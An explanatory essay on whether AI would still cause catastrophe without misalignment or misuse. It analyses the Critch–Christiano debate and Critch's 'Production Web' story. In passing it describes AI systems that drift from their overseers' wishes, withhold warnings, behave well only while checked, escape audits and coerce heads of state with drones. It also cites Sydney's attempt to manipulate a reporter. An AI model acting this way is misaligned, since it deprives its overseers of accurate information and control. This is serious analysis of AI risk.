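# Would AI still cause a catastrophe if no system were misaligned and no one misused it?

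## What is the test, and where does it come from?

People who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have mostly worried that a very capable system might pursue goals nobody wanted it to have (misalignment), or that a person might do harm with a system that works as designed (misuse). Alignment research is meant to address misalignment, while access controls, user screening and criminal law are meant to address misuse.

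The residual-risk test is a thought experiment about what would be left if both attempts succeeded. Take the arrival of very capable AI, remove all misalignment and all misuse from it, and ask how much risk of catastrophe remains. In this imagined world every AI system tries to do what the people it serves want, and nobody uses one maliciously. The rest stays as it is. Companies compete, governments distrust each other, and people make honest mistakes or hand work to machines because machines do it more cheaply. The residual risk is the probability of catastrophe in that world, beyond what it would be without AI:

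residual risk = P(catastrophe, given AI without misalignment or misuse) − P(catastrophe, given no AI)

The second term is there because a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill a great many people with or without AI, and that danger shouldn't count against AI. (It follows that the residual risk could be negative, if well-behaved AI made the old dangers smaller.)

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 100 million people, or something comparably bad morally. The permanent loss of human control over the future meets the second condition, even if nobody dies. This threshold is lower than the one for an "existential" catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. A war that killed 200 million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within a century.

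The test also depends on what "misalignment" means. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), defined intent alignment as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns motive, so an intent-aligned system can still misread a request or overlook a side effect. The "you" is only the system's principal, the person or institution on whose behalf it acts. Two companies in a ruinous price war may each have an AI that serves its own company faithfully, and by this definition both systems are aligned. A stricter definition of "aligned" or a broader definition of "malicious" would exclude more from the imagined world.

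An episode from 2011 shows how software can produce an outcome no one intended while following its instructions. The biologist Michael Eisen was looking on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics text. Used copies started at $35.54, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, explained that one seller's software set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other's software set its price at 127% of the first's. Each full round therefore raised the price by about 27%, enough to take a book from $106 to more than $20 million in a little over fifty rounds. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Then one seller noticed and cut its price to $106.23, the other priced its copy at $134.97, and the climb began again.

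Each rule made some sense by itself. Sellers ordinarily undercut rivals by a fraction of a per cent. A commenter on Anderson's post described how the 27% markup could work for a shop with no stock, which could list a book at a premium and buy the rival's copy if an order came in. The example is limited because these were fixed rules, not systems trying to help anyone. A capable assistant trying to make money for its seller might well have noticed that no one would pay millions for the book.

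### Misuse, accidents and the last step in the chain

Much of the thinking behind the test comes from a short article on AI policy. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, surveyed the field, the usual practice was to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice: faked video for political disruption, say, or small drones that carry bombs to a target. Accidents meant harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. (Accidents in this sense are a wider class than misalignment. The car may be trying to do precisely what its passenger wants.)

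Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both ideas direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, to the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. This leads policymakers to remedies that also concern the last step, such as writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous products and punishing culprits. But the chain is often much longer, and technology can cause harm earlier in it by changing the circumstances in which people make decisions. These circumstances include structural factors, which are features of a situation, such as its incentives, that push even competent and well-meaning actors towards harmful choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this structural view as a perspective to use alongside the other two, rather than as a third category of risk.

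Their illustration was the outbreak of the First World War. European armies in 1914 moved by rail, and the railway schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or hardly at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war that many participants saw as defensive. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. The best-known version of the argument is by the historian A. J. P. Taylor. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes him as writing that railway timetables "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen.

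Historians dispute this example, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, and the dispute affects what it can illustrate. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues still disagreed strongly in *New Light on 1914?* (2017). The case for blaming the timetables rests on Germany's war plan. Germany could mobilise faster than Russia and planned to use that lead to defeat France before turning east. Every day of Russian preparation reduced the lead, so German generals pressed their government to act even though there was still time to negotiate. Trachtenberg largely agrees that Russia's mobilisation cut short a political process that might have ended in a settlement. But he warns against taking this too far, because the governments became interested in a settlement only once military preparations made war look likely.

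Dale Copeland, replying to him in the same forum, rejects that account. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, since it might never again have so good a chance to fight Russia, and that the exact order of the mobilisations is a distraction. If Copeland is right, 1914 is a poor example of a war with structural causes. It looks much more like misuse, because one government wanted the war and used the railways to help carry it out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's general point doesn't depend on whether Copeland is right, but anyone who cites 1914 as proof that wars can happen without anyone wanting them is relying on a contested reading.

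### From one agent to all of them

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the structural perspective from the misuse and accident perspectives by the "what if" question behind each. Someone thinking about misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives or removing their access, while someone thinking about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. In both cases, better behaviour by one agent would have made the harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

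The book about flies fails this condition, because the spiral would have stopped if either seller had capped its price. The article's nuclear example fits better. Deterrence depends on each state being able to retaliate after a first strike. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear that it could lose its weapons in a single strike, and in a crisis it would feel pressure to escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. A calmer leader on one side would not make that side's missiles any harder to find, and the other side would still have its own reasons for fear. The AI would have worked as intended, and the fighting need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

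However, the one-agent counterfactual does not distinguish a dangerous structure from a large number of dangerous agents. Suppose twenty laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 87.8%. Making one laboratory's system perfectly safe lowers this only to 86.5%, so the problem looks structural by the one-agent standard. But the risk comes entirely from misalignment, and making all twenty systems safe would eliminate it.

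The residual-risk test deals with this by imagining a world in which every AI system is aligned and no one is malicious. Any remaining danger must come from what well-meaning people and aligned systems do to one another under competition, distrust or ignorance, rather than from another laboratory's misaligned system or another terrorist. This makes the test much harder to pass than the 2019 counterfactual, so a positive result is more informative.

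### Sources and risk factors

The test distinguishes two roles that competition and failed coordination might play. A source of risk can bring about a catastrophe without any of the other listed sources. A risk factor makes a catastrophe from another source more likely or more severe. The term "risk factor" comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord said risk factors cut across the usual list of asteroids, pandemics, AI and so on, and raise the overall level of existential risk, though they may not pose such a risk by themselves. His main example was war between great powers. He guessed that ruling it out for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk. He also named mass unemployment, if AI displaces much human labour, because distressed nations might turn to radical policies and become worse at handling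 other dangers.

Something can be both a source of risk and a risk factor. Ord told Fitch that climate change carries a small direct risk of existential catastrophe and plays a larger part as a risk factor. The reference entry *Existential risk factor*, which cites his book, allows for this by defining a risk factor as any factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. So if the test shows that failed coordination is a source of risk, it may also be a risk factor. Even if the residual risk turns out to be zero, coordination could still matter a great deal.

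Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article contains a possible example of a source and one of a risk factor. The nuclear example may be a source, since nothing in it misbehaves. The possible risk factor is in their account of a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Competition led to the death by making the car unsafe, and the same pressure would have done no harm that day if the brake had been on.

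Ord also measures a risk factor by subtraction, but he removes the factor itself and looks at how far the total risk falls. That doesn't show whether the factor could cause a catastrophe without misalignment or misuse. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from AI is 10%, and would be 4% if developers did not compete. Competition then accounts for six percentage points. All six might come from companies rushing out misaligned systems, which would make competition purely a risk factor. Or two of the six might remain even if every system were aligned and no one misused any of them, which would make competition a source of risk as well. We could tell the two cases apart only by removing the misalignment and misuse.

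### Why the answer matters

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lead to catastrophe. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain. Misaligned AGI might take over. Someone who controls aligned AGI might use it to dominate the world. A state might start a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Rapid disruptions might weaken one social system after another until they collapse together. People might gradually hand power to AI systems that each do what their users intend, until society no longer responds to human wishes. They argue that solving alignment in every leading system would by itself eliminate only the risk of a takeover by misaligned AGI.

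Preventing all misuse as well would remove the second danger and leave three, at least if starting a preventive war doesn't count as misuse. That is a reason to take the test seriously, but it is far from an established result, because the list is a collection of hypotheses from the literature and gives no probabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also grant that aligned AGI might help with the remaining dangers, so the remaining risk depends heavily on how much it would help.

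If the residual risk is large, alignment research and misuse prevention could both succeed completely and still not be enough, so treaties, regulation and other means of coordination would also be necessary. If the residual risk is close to zero, coordination is still worth having because it reduces the pressure to release unsafe systems, but the case for it weakens as the alignment and misuse problems get solved. Some classifications already lean towards one answer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, places race dynamics and coordination failures among "risk amplifiers", apart from its three main categories of misuse, misalignment and systemic risk.

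Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislation, public deliberation and cultural adjustment are slow, and that nobody can speed them up at will. If some of the danger would remain without misalignment or misuse, a government that waits for the technical problems to be solved before working on the political ones may start too late.

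## What exactly is removed from the imagined world?

Two people can apply the residual-risk test to the same story and get opposite answers because they mean different things by "aligned" or "misuse". Something like this happened in an online discussion between Christiano and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who worries that competition could drive humanity extinct even if each company's AI does what the company wants. Critch had told stories about automated companies that gradually use up the resources people need to live. Christiano couldn't see why aligned systems would let this happen, so they examined the decisions of a single system.

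### The automated chief executive

In Critch's example, a company puts an AI system in charge of its operations. At first the system meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it where its decisions have strayed. But the meetings are slow and make the company uncompetitive, so the board tells the system to check in less and less. Even if the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

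Critch calls this system highly aligned because it sped up when the board told it to. He doesn't call it perfectly aligned, and he wasn't sure whether he would pick "aligned" or "misaligned" if he had to choose one. Christiano calls it a central example of misalignment because, in his view, a system isn't trying to do what the board wants if it keeps the board content from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants. He would say the same of a system that takes people's property and won't return it on request, or one that behaves well only while someone can check.

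Critch and Christiano seem to disagree about what the meetings are for. Critch thinks they keep the system aligned, so a company that skips them ends up with a less aligned system. Christiano's view is that a system that needs constant checking to stay on course wasn't aligned to begin with. Another participant suggested that the answer depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team could do one within a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and competition kept the company from making even a small correction. If a check-in took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, it was badly misaligned all along.

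"Aligned" has at least three readings here. On the weak reading, an aligned AI carries out its principal's current instructions. The executive easily meets this standard, so any catastrophe that follows counts towards the residual risk. But systems that nobody would want also meet it. An executive that foresaw the deaths of the whole board and kept quiet because nobody had asked would count as aligned. If that world ended in catastrophe, we would learn only that obedience isn't enough to prevent one.

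The standard reading adds that the system informs its principal honestly and returns control when asked. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests similar training targets, such as telling the user what the system is doing, checking before important and irreversible actions, and acting cautiously after unexpectedly negative feedback. Critch's example doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the automated executive meets this standard. An order to skip routine meetings doesn't excuse the executive from telling the board if it sees that its strategy, combined with its competitors' strategies, will probably make the planet unlivable. If the board then wants the company back, the executive has to hand it over. An executive that would do both is aligned in the standard sense, even if the board hears the warning and tells it to carry on because stopping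 alone would ruin the company.

A weakly aligned system would follow an instruction to return control, so requiring it to return control makes a difference only when an earlier instruction gets in the way. Suppose the board orders the executive to sign twenty-year contracts that nobody can cancel. A weakly aligned executive signs them, while one that is aligned in the standard sense first points out that the board won't be able to change its mind. If the board still insists, it gives up control knowingly.

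On the strong reading, an aligned AI serves what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The AI executive in Critch's example would then serve everyone, including people outside its company. Neither it nor its counterparts elsewhere would willingly join a race that ends in disaster, so the race could start only if all of them were mistaken about where it leads.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed a scale of things an AI might be aligned with, from instructions through intentions, preferences and interests to values. Großmann (2026) takes up this scale in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. The weak reading is about instructions, the standard reading is somewhere near intentions, and the strong reading is about something close to values.

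### Nearly perfect alignment

Critch also objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no property, because a number very close to 1 isn't 1. One to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Suppose, for example, that an executive makes a million decisions, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of seriously conflicting with what the board wants. We should expect about a hundred serious conflicts, and there's essentially no chance of avoiding them all. An even chance of avoiding them all would require an error rate of about 7 in 10 million.

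Many bad decisions cause a catastrophe only if one of them is fatal or they build on each other. Großmann gives some reasons why they might compound. A system that copies itself can spread a single failure to many places, and competition can favour behaviour that improves performance at the expense of alignment. But a system that is close enough to aligned might correct its own errors, so that they shrink over time. Critch considers this possibility but doubts that it applies to a wide range of systems. Christiano is willing to talk about degrees of alignment, and thinks a single number would oversimplify them, but he doesn't think the automated executive is a borderline case.

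The residual-risk test sets the degree of alignment to exactly 1. This matters for how we classify Critch's example, because he describes boards that each accept a gradual fall in alignment for fear of their competitors. If the fall is what kills people, competition was a risk factor and not a source of risk. (A residual risk of zero would also be less comforting than it sounds, since nobody is likely to build systems at exactly 1.)

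Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, agree that alignment comes in degrees. They warn that some partial alignment could leave nearly the same danger of an AI takeover and create much more danger of misuse. They also distinguish static alignment, where the system's goals match the principal's current goals, from dynamic alignment, where they continue to match after the principal changes its mind. The test requires dynamic alignment. If an executive kept pursuing last year's strategy after the board had dropped it, any damage after that would come from misalignment.

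### Whose wishes, and which ones?

An AI is always aligned with some person or group, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the alignment target. They note that alignment with the target doesn't limit how badly an AI may frustrate the aims of people outside it. A broader target leaves fewer people out, and if it includes everyone whose interests matter morally, misuse is impossible by definition because there is no one outside the target to harm. The strong reading comes close to this, since an AI that serves humanity as a whole won't help a terrorist. Anyone who adopts that reading hardly needs to remove misuse separately.

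It's harder to say what a principal wants when the principal is a firm. The law can treat a firm as a single agent. For example, the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, counts a corporation as a "person" where relevant. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a doctrine under which courts can combine the knowledge and purposes of several employees into one corporate mind, even if no employee had the full picture. This doctrine helps courts assign blame, but it doesn't settle what an automated executive should do when the directors want growth, the shareholders want dividends, and both groups also want the air to stay safe to breathe.

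On a related point, Christiano asked Critch why a company aligned with its shareholders would maximise production when it could deliver something of value to them instead. Another participant replied that real firms mostly try to maximise the value of their shares, which isn't the same as benefiting the people who own them. If that's right, an executive could faithfully serve the firm's official goal and still fail everyone connected with it. The simplest way to avoid this is to equate an institution's wishes with those of the people entitled to instruct the system, meaning the board for a firm and the government for a state. An uncomfortable consequence is that an AI that helps a government ignore its citizens still counts as aligned on the weak and standard readings.

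Even one person can want incompatible things. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) describes a person as a set of parts with different goals, plus some procedure that turns those goals into action. "What the person wants" could mean what the procedure produces, what the parts want, or what a better procedure would produce. The paper gives two examples of how an assistant can go wrong. In the first, you ask for help to be more productive at work, and the assistant makes you care less about your friends, family, sports and art. In the second, you ask for a nice holiday destination for you and your partner, and the assistant simulates years of your inner debates, concludes that deep down you want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke the fight.

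The standard reading deals with the productivity example fairly well, since an honest assistant would tell you what it was about to do to your friendships. The holiday example is more of a problem for the strong reading, because under that reading the assistant acts on what you would conclude after long reflection. The best-known attempt to define such a goal is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit and Hadshar think it at least aims at the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could build. A thought experiment can use a goal that nobody knows how to build, but it's hard to say what a world full of strongly aligned AI would be like if nobody can say what the AI would be trying to do.

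On the standard reading, the executive acts on the wishes the board has now, once the board has heard what the system knows. The imagined world therefore still includes short-sighted wishes. If the board cares about the next ten years but not the next hundred, the executive plans for ten. When the board's wishes conflict, some will go unmet whatever the executive does, so the board's later regret isn't proof of misalignment.

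### Mistakes and successors

Honest errors of competence also stay, because intent alignment concerns only motive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise treats mistakes as a separate area from misuse and misalignment. (It puts structural risks in another area of their own, and doesn't try to address them because they need bespoke approaches.)

Some mistakes would be very hard to avoid. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which looks harmless. Later, a new pathogen appears that depends on a closely related interaction, and the same capability becomes useful for doing harm. The system did nothing wrong, given what anyone could have known at the time.

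A positive residual risk therefore isn't automatically evidence about competition. A single aligned system might ruin the climate while trying to repair it, even if it had no rivals. Defining an aligned system as one that achieves what people want, as some researchers do, would exclude such cases. But that definition would also count a system that tried and failed to prevent a war as misaligned, so the test would exclude almost every catastrophe.

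A more awkward question is whether an AI still counts as aligned if it builds a riskier successor. Christiano's definition allows an aligned system to build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. The principal might even knowingly accept the danger. Suppose the automated executive tells its board that it can build a successor good enough to keep the company in business, but that it estimates only a 90% chance that the successor will be aligned. The board approves. The executive has been honest and has done what the board wanted, so it counts as aligned under both the weak and the standard readings.

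If each generation takes the same gamble, the chance that five successors in a row are all aligned is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The 41% chance that at least one is misaligned isn't part of the residual risk, because under the test every system is aligned, including successors. So the pressure that made the board gamble is a risk factor. But a successor that is aligned and more prone to mistakes stays in the imagined world.

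### From purpose to negligence

"Malice" also needs a boundary, a problem criminal lawyers have long worked on. Under the *Model Penal Code*, people cause a result purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have acted in the same situation.

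The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* distinguishes knowledge from purpose with an example. A children's rights campaigner blows up a factory that relies on child labour. The campaigner is practically certain that the night guard will die, but would prefer not to injure the guard. The campaigner therefore kills the guard knowingly but not purposely.

Narrow misuse requires an aim to harm, so it corresponds to purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses this narrow sense when it describes misuse as deliberate harm. Broad misuse also includes knowingly imposing grave risk on others. The person only has to know that the risk exists, so broad misuse extends to recklessness. For example, a company might release an AI-designed organism while believing there's a 5% chance of ecological collapse. It isn't practically certain of harm, so under the Code it wouldn't be causing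 the collapse knowingly. But it is probably reckless, and its conduct is misuse in the broad sense. A company that never thought about the danger is at most negligent, and its conduct isn't misuse in either sense.

The narrow version of misuse is very narrow by legal standards. A model criminal code from the U.S. Institute of Peace counts both purposeful and knowing acts as intentional. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that recklessness is often the minimum for a criminal offence, while civil law mostly deals with negligence. Broad misuse is therefore closer to what a court would punish.

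That doesn't make the broad reading the better choice for the test, because it gives strange results for races. Suppose several governments race to build a dangerous technology with the help of aligned AI, and none of them realises how dangerous it is. This isn't misuse. Then a scientist publishes a convincing warning, and they all carry on because each fears the others. On the broad reading, the same race is now misuse and is removed from the imagined world. The residual risk falls because people understand the danger better, although the danger itself hasn't changed. One could say that the governments' risk-taking is justified, since each would be worse off if it stopped alone. But then whether the race counts as misuse depends on how much a rival's behaviour can excuse, which is close to what the test was supposed to help us find out.

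### Accidents, armies and Bob

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks that most of the existential risk from AI falls into this middle region. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that "accident" suggests something unpredictable and so excuses developers for a danger they should have taken seriously. "Misuse" suggests someone who causes exactly the disaster they intended, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He instead expects people to act out of ordinary selfishness, accepting some extra risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He considers this the default for any unregulated technology that can seriously harm third parties.

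Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone when the subject is a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he still worried that talk of accidents makes it sound as if the solution is for developers to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

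Shah is right about how people use the word, I think most readers would agree, but the residual-risk test doesn't depend on it.

A company can be fully to blame for a disaster it didn't intend, and on the narrow reading that disaster stays in the imagined world. But much of the recklessness Krueger describes would cause harm through misaligned systems, which the test removes anyway, so only the reckless use of aligned systems remains.

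Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described such a case in the same discussion. The generals of two countries each want their AI to help them win a war, even if that means killing enemies and civilians. Each AI does what its generals want, and together the AIs kill everyone. Byrnes counts this as neither an accident nor misuse. On the narrow reading, the case probably stays in the imagined world, if we set aside the harm that any army means to do to its enemy. On the broad reading, it stays only if the generals had no idea that the war might kill everyone.

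*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, separates weapons that criminals or states build to do harm from "willful indifference", where the creators of an AI let harm happen as a side effect of pursuing something like profit or influence. The narrow reading of misuse covers the weapons, and the broad reading adds the indifference. The taxonomy also has a category for harm from technology with so many creators that no one is uniquely accountable, which fits neither reading well.

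An example from the researcher Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) shows why. A businessman called Bob is considering an AI system that plans business strategy and will make the difference between his business thriving and struggling. He suspects that if people keep adopting such systems, AI will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles even if their owners expect climate change to be a disaster in the distant future. Eventually the AI systems use all the resources in the universe to keep a lot of 21st-century businesses nominally successful, and humanity loses the long future it might have had.

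Grace argues that this disaster needed both a misaligned AI and a Bob willing to misuse it. The test removes her version because the AI systems in it have strange goals of their own. But we can change the example so that each system serves its owner. If Bob and everyone like him care about their businesses and not about the year 2500, their systems will look after the businesses, leaving no one to look after the year 2500. The weak and standard readings keep this version, but the strong reading removes it, assuming that humanity would care about the distant future on reflection.

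Bob isn't a misuser on the narrow reading, because he doesn't aim at harm. On the broad reading, it's unclear whether he is. He knows roughly where things are heading, but if a million businesses make the same choice, his own purchase hardly changes the outcome. He adds a tiny amount to a grave risk, which isn't the same as imposing one. If we judge people one at a time, the future in this story is lost without anyone being guilty of broad misuse.

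### Taking power with good intentions

Suppose a head of government uses aligned AI to take permanent control of the world in order to end war and poverty. The ruler wants everyone to be better off and takes care that nobody gets hurt. Many people would still call this a catastrophe, because everyone else has lost their say over the future.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that most cases in which an AI's goals give other people's interests no weight lead to misuse. The ruler could answer that the plan gives great weight to everyone's interests, though none to their votes. On the narrow reading, the seizure of power isn't misuse and stays in the imagined world, because the ruler doesn't want anyone to be worse off. Someone could object that purpose in the legal sense depends on the result a person aims at, not on whether they think it bad. The ruler aims at everyone else's loss of power,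 so if that loss is the harm, the ruler aims at the harm. The broad reading avoids this dispute. It counts the seizure as misuse because a ruler whom nobody can remove knowingly exposes everyone to a grave risk of bad rule.

The disagreement could change the answer greatly. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the discussion of Krueger's post, considered the risk of global totalitarianism small but not negligible if alignment is solved. He thought there was more risk from developers without moral humility who damage humanity's long-term prospects in less extreme ways. If most of the residual risk came from deliberate seizures like these, we would learn little from it about failed coordination, so it makes sense to count them separately. But a company that comes to dominate the economy without planning to stays in the imagined world on either reading, as long as it doesn't foresee the danger.

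### When the definitions decide the answer

The answer can depend entirely on how we define misalignment and misuse. Since nobody wants to go extinct, we could count any extinction as proof that some AI failed to do what people wanted, or that someone did something wicked. One participant in the discussion between Critch and Christiano wrote that there is a sense in which a catastrophic outcome must involve misalignment. If we reason like this, the residual risk is zero by definition, and nothing we could learn about companies, governments or AI would change it.

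Großmann objects to this way of reasoning because people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended if nobody specified the intention beforehand. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The system would have looked perfectly aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later did severe harm, someone who judged by results would have to say that the system had been misaligned all along. Großmann recommends judging an action by what was knowable at the time, as negligence law does.

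Critch made a similar demand of his critics. He asked one of them whether she had inferred misalignment from the bad ending or from a particular decision, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system might have made any decision she named. This is a fair rule for both parts of the test. Someone who blames misalignment should be able to point to a decision that an aligned system wouldn't have made, given the information it had, and someone who blames misuse should be able to identify a person and say what that person wanted or knew. Christiano's case against the automated executive largely meets this standard because he identifies a specific failure. He asks why an aligned executive wouldn't sit down with the board and explain where things were heading.

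It's just as easy to cheat in the other direction, by choosing the principal and the wish after the event. Nearly any behaviour can then count as aligned, and nearly any disaster can count towards the residual risk. In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. Most people took this as plain misalignment. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the reporter presumably wanted a shocking story and got one. Part of Microsoft probably wanted attention and got it, so we could call Sydney aligned by choosing either as the principal.

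The strong reading also has a problem, as a small example shows. Two companies each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An AI that serves only its own company does better by racing whatever the other company does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both companies race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

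Now suppose both systems care about the total. If the other company holds back, holding back gives a total of 6 and racing gives 4. If the other company races, holding back gives 4 and racing gives 2. Both systems therefore hold back. This follows from our assumption that they want the same thing, which is what the strong reading amounts to, so it doesn't show that aligned AI solves the problem. Systems with a shared goal have no conflicting interests, though they might still fail because they have different information. Defining alignment as a property of whole groups of AI systems can also rule out the problem by assumption, if a group counts as aligned only when its members produce a good result together.

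The most informative version of the test therefore combines the standard reading of alignment with the narrow reading of misuse. It removes the systems that alignment research tries to prevent and the people nearly everyone would call malicious, but leaves the conflicts of interest in place. It is also useful to know when another reading would change the verdict on a case.

| Reading | What it removes | What it leaves in place | The automated chief executive |
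|---|---|---|---|
| Weak alignment | AI that doesn't carry out its principal's current instructions | Obedient AI that keeps quiet about danger | Aligned |
| Standard alignment | Also AI that misleads its principal or won't return control | Conflicts between principals, short-sighted wishes, honest mistakes | Aligned if it warns the board and would hand back control |
| Strong alignment | Also AI that serves its principal at humanity's expense | Honest mistakes and missing information | Misaligned if it knowingly joins a ruinous race |
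| Narrow misuse | Use of AI with the aim of harming | Reckless races, well-meant seizures of power, Bob | The board isn't misusing it |
| Broad misuse | Also use that knowingly imposes grave risk on others | Dangers nobody foresees, or to which each person adds very little | The board is misusing it if it knows that its own choice puts others in grave danger |

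## Could competition between companies alone end in catastrophe?

Companies that replace people with capable AI may be able to produce more cheaply than rivals that don't. It's easy to see how this could put many people out of work, but harder to see how it could kill them. The best-known attempt to explain how is Critch's story of the Production Web, from his post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The automated chief executive that he and Christiano argued about runs one of the companies in the story.

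### The Production Web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Software firms use it to build "management assistants", which study a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. The software proves able to manage staff directly and even settle conflicts between them. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, some to do the chief executive's job, and those without it begin to fall behind their competitors.

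Automated companies negotiate faster, so they trade more and more with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the whole group can run without any input from outside. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have no human workers left. (The workers get very generous retirement packages.)

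For a while people benefit from this, because goods and services become extremely cheap. But the companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Directors can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. Antitrust cases become nearly impossible to bring, because they depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing until they have used up or ruined things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

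Critch then retells the story in two other versions, both of which end the same way as the original. In one, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do. In the other, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or become insignificant.

There is also a fast version, most of which happens within two years. Automated trading organisations strike deals with almost every major company by day 150, and later build factories that each produce five more factories a day. However, they send armed drones to pressure heads of state into cooperating. If the owners ordered this, it is hard to call that anything but misuse, and if they didn't, it is misalignment. The fast version is therefore little evidence about the risk that would remain without either.

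### Swapping the actors

Critch calls what these versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose outcome hardly depends on which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but who is at the front may change. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can even be easier than stopping a single member from going along.

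A process like this usually has a control loop that keeps it going, which in the Production Web is competitive pressure. When a function is slower than it could be, either its operators automate it or a faster rival replaces them, so it matters little whether managers or engineers are automated first. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a single AI system or company wouldn't be enough, and that changing how companies interact might be easier. He adds that some of these processes are good, and he supports a proposal to let regulators compete in their own market.

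But as with the twenty laboratories, the outcome may still depend on what all the agents share, so the residual-risk test changes every company at once.

Critch's story includes some misalignment from the start. The companies' real objectives are opaque sets of parameters that no owner chose, left over from the early days of the software boom. To use the story in the test, we have to replace the companies' systems with ones that try to do what their owners want and see whether the ending still follows.

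### Four premises

Stripped of its details, the argument has four premises:

1. Companies that automate more take markets from companies that automate less.
2. Human oversight costs speed, so companies under pressure give it up.
3. No company can stop alone, because its rivals would take its place.
4. Production eventually uses up resources that people need to live.

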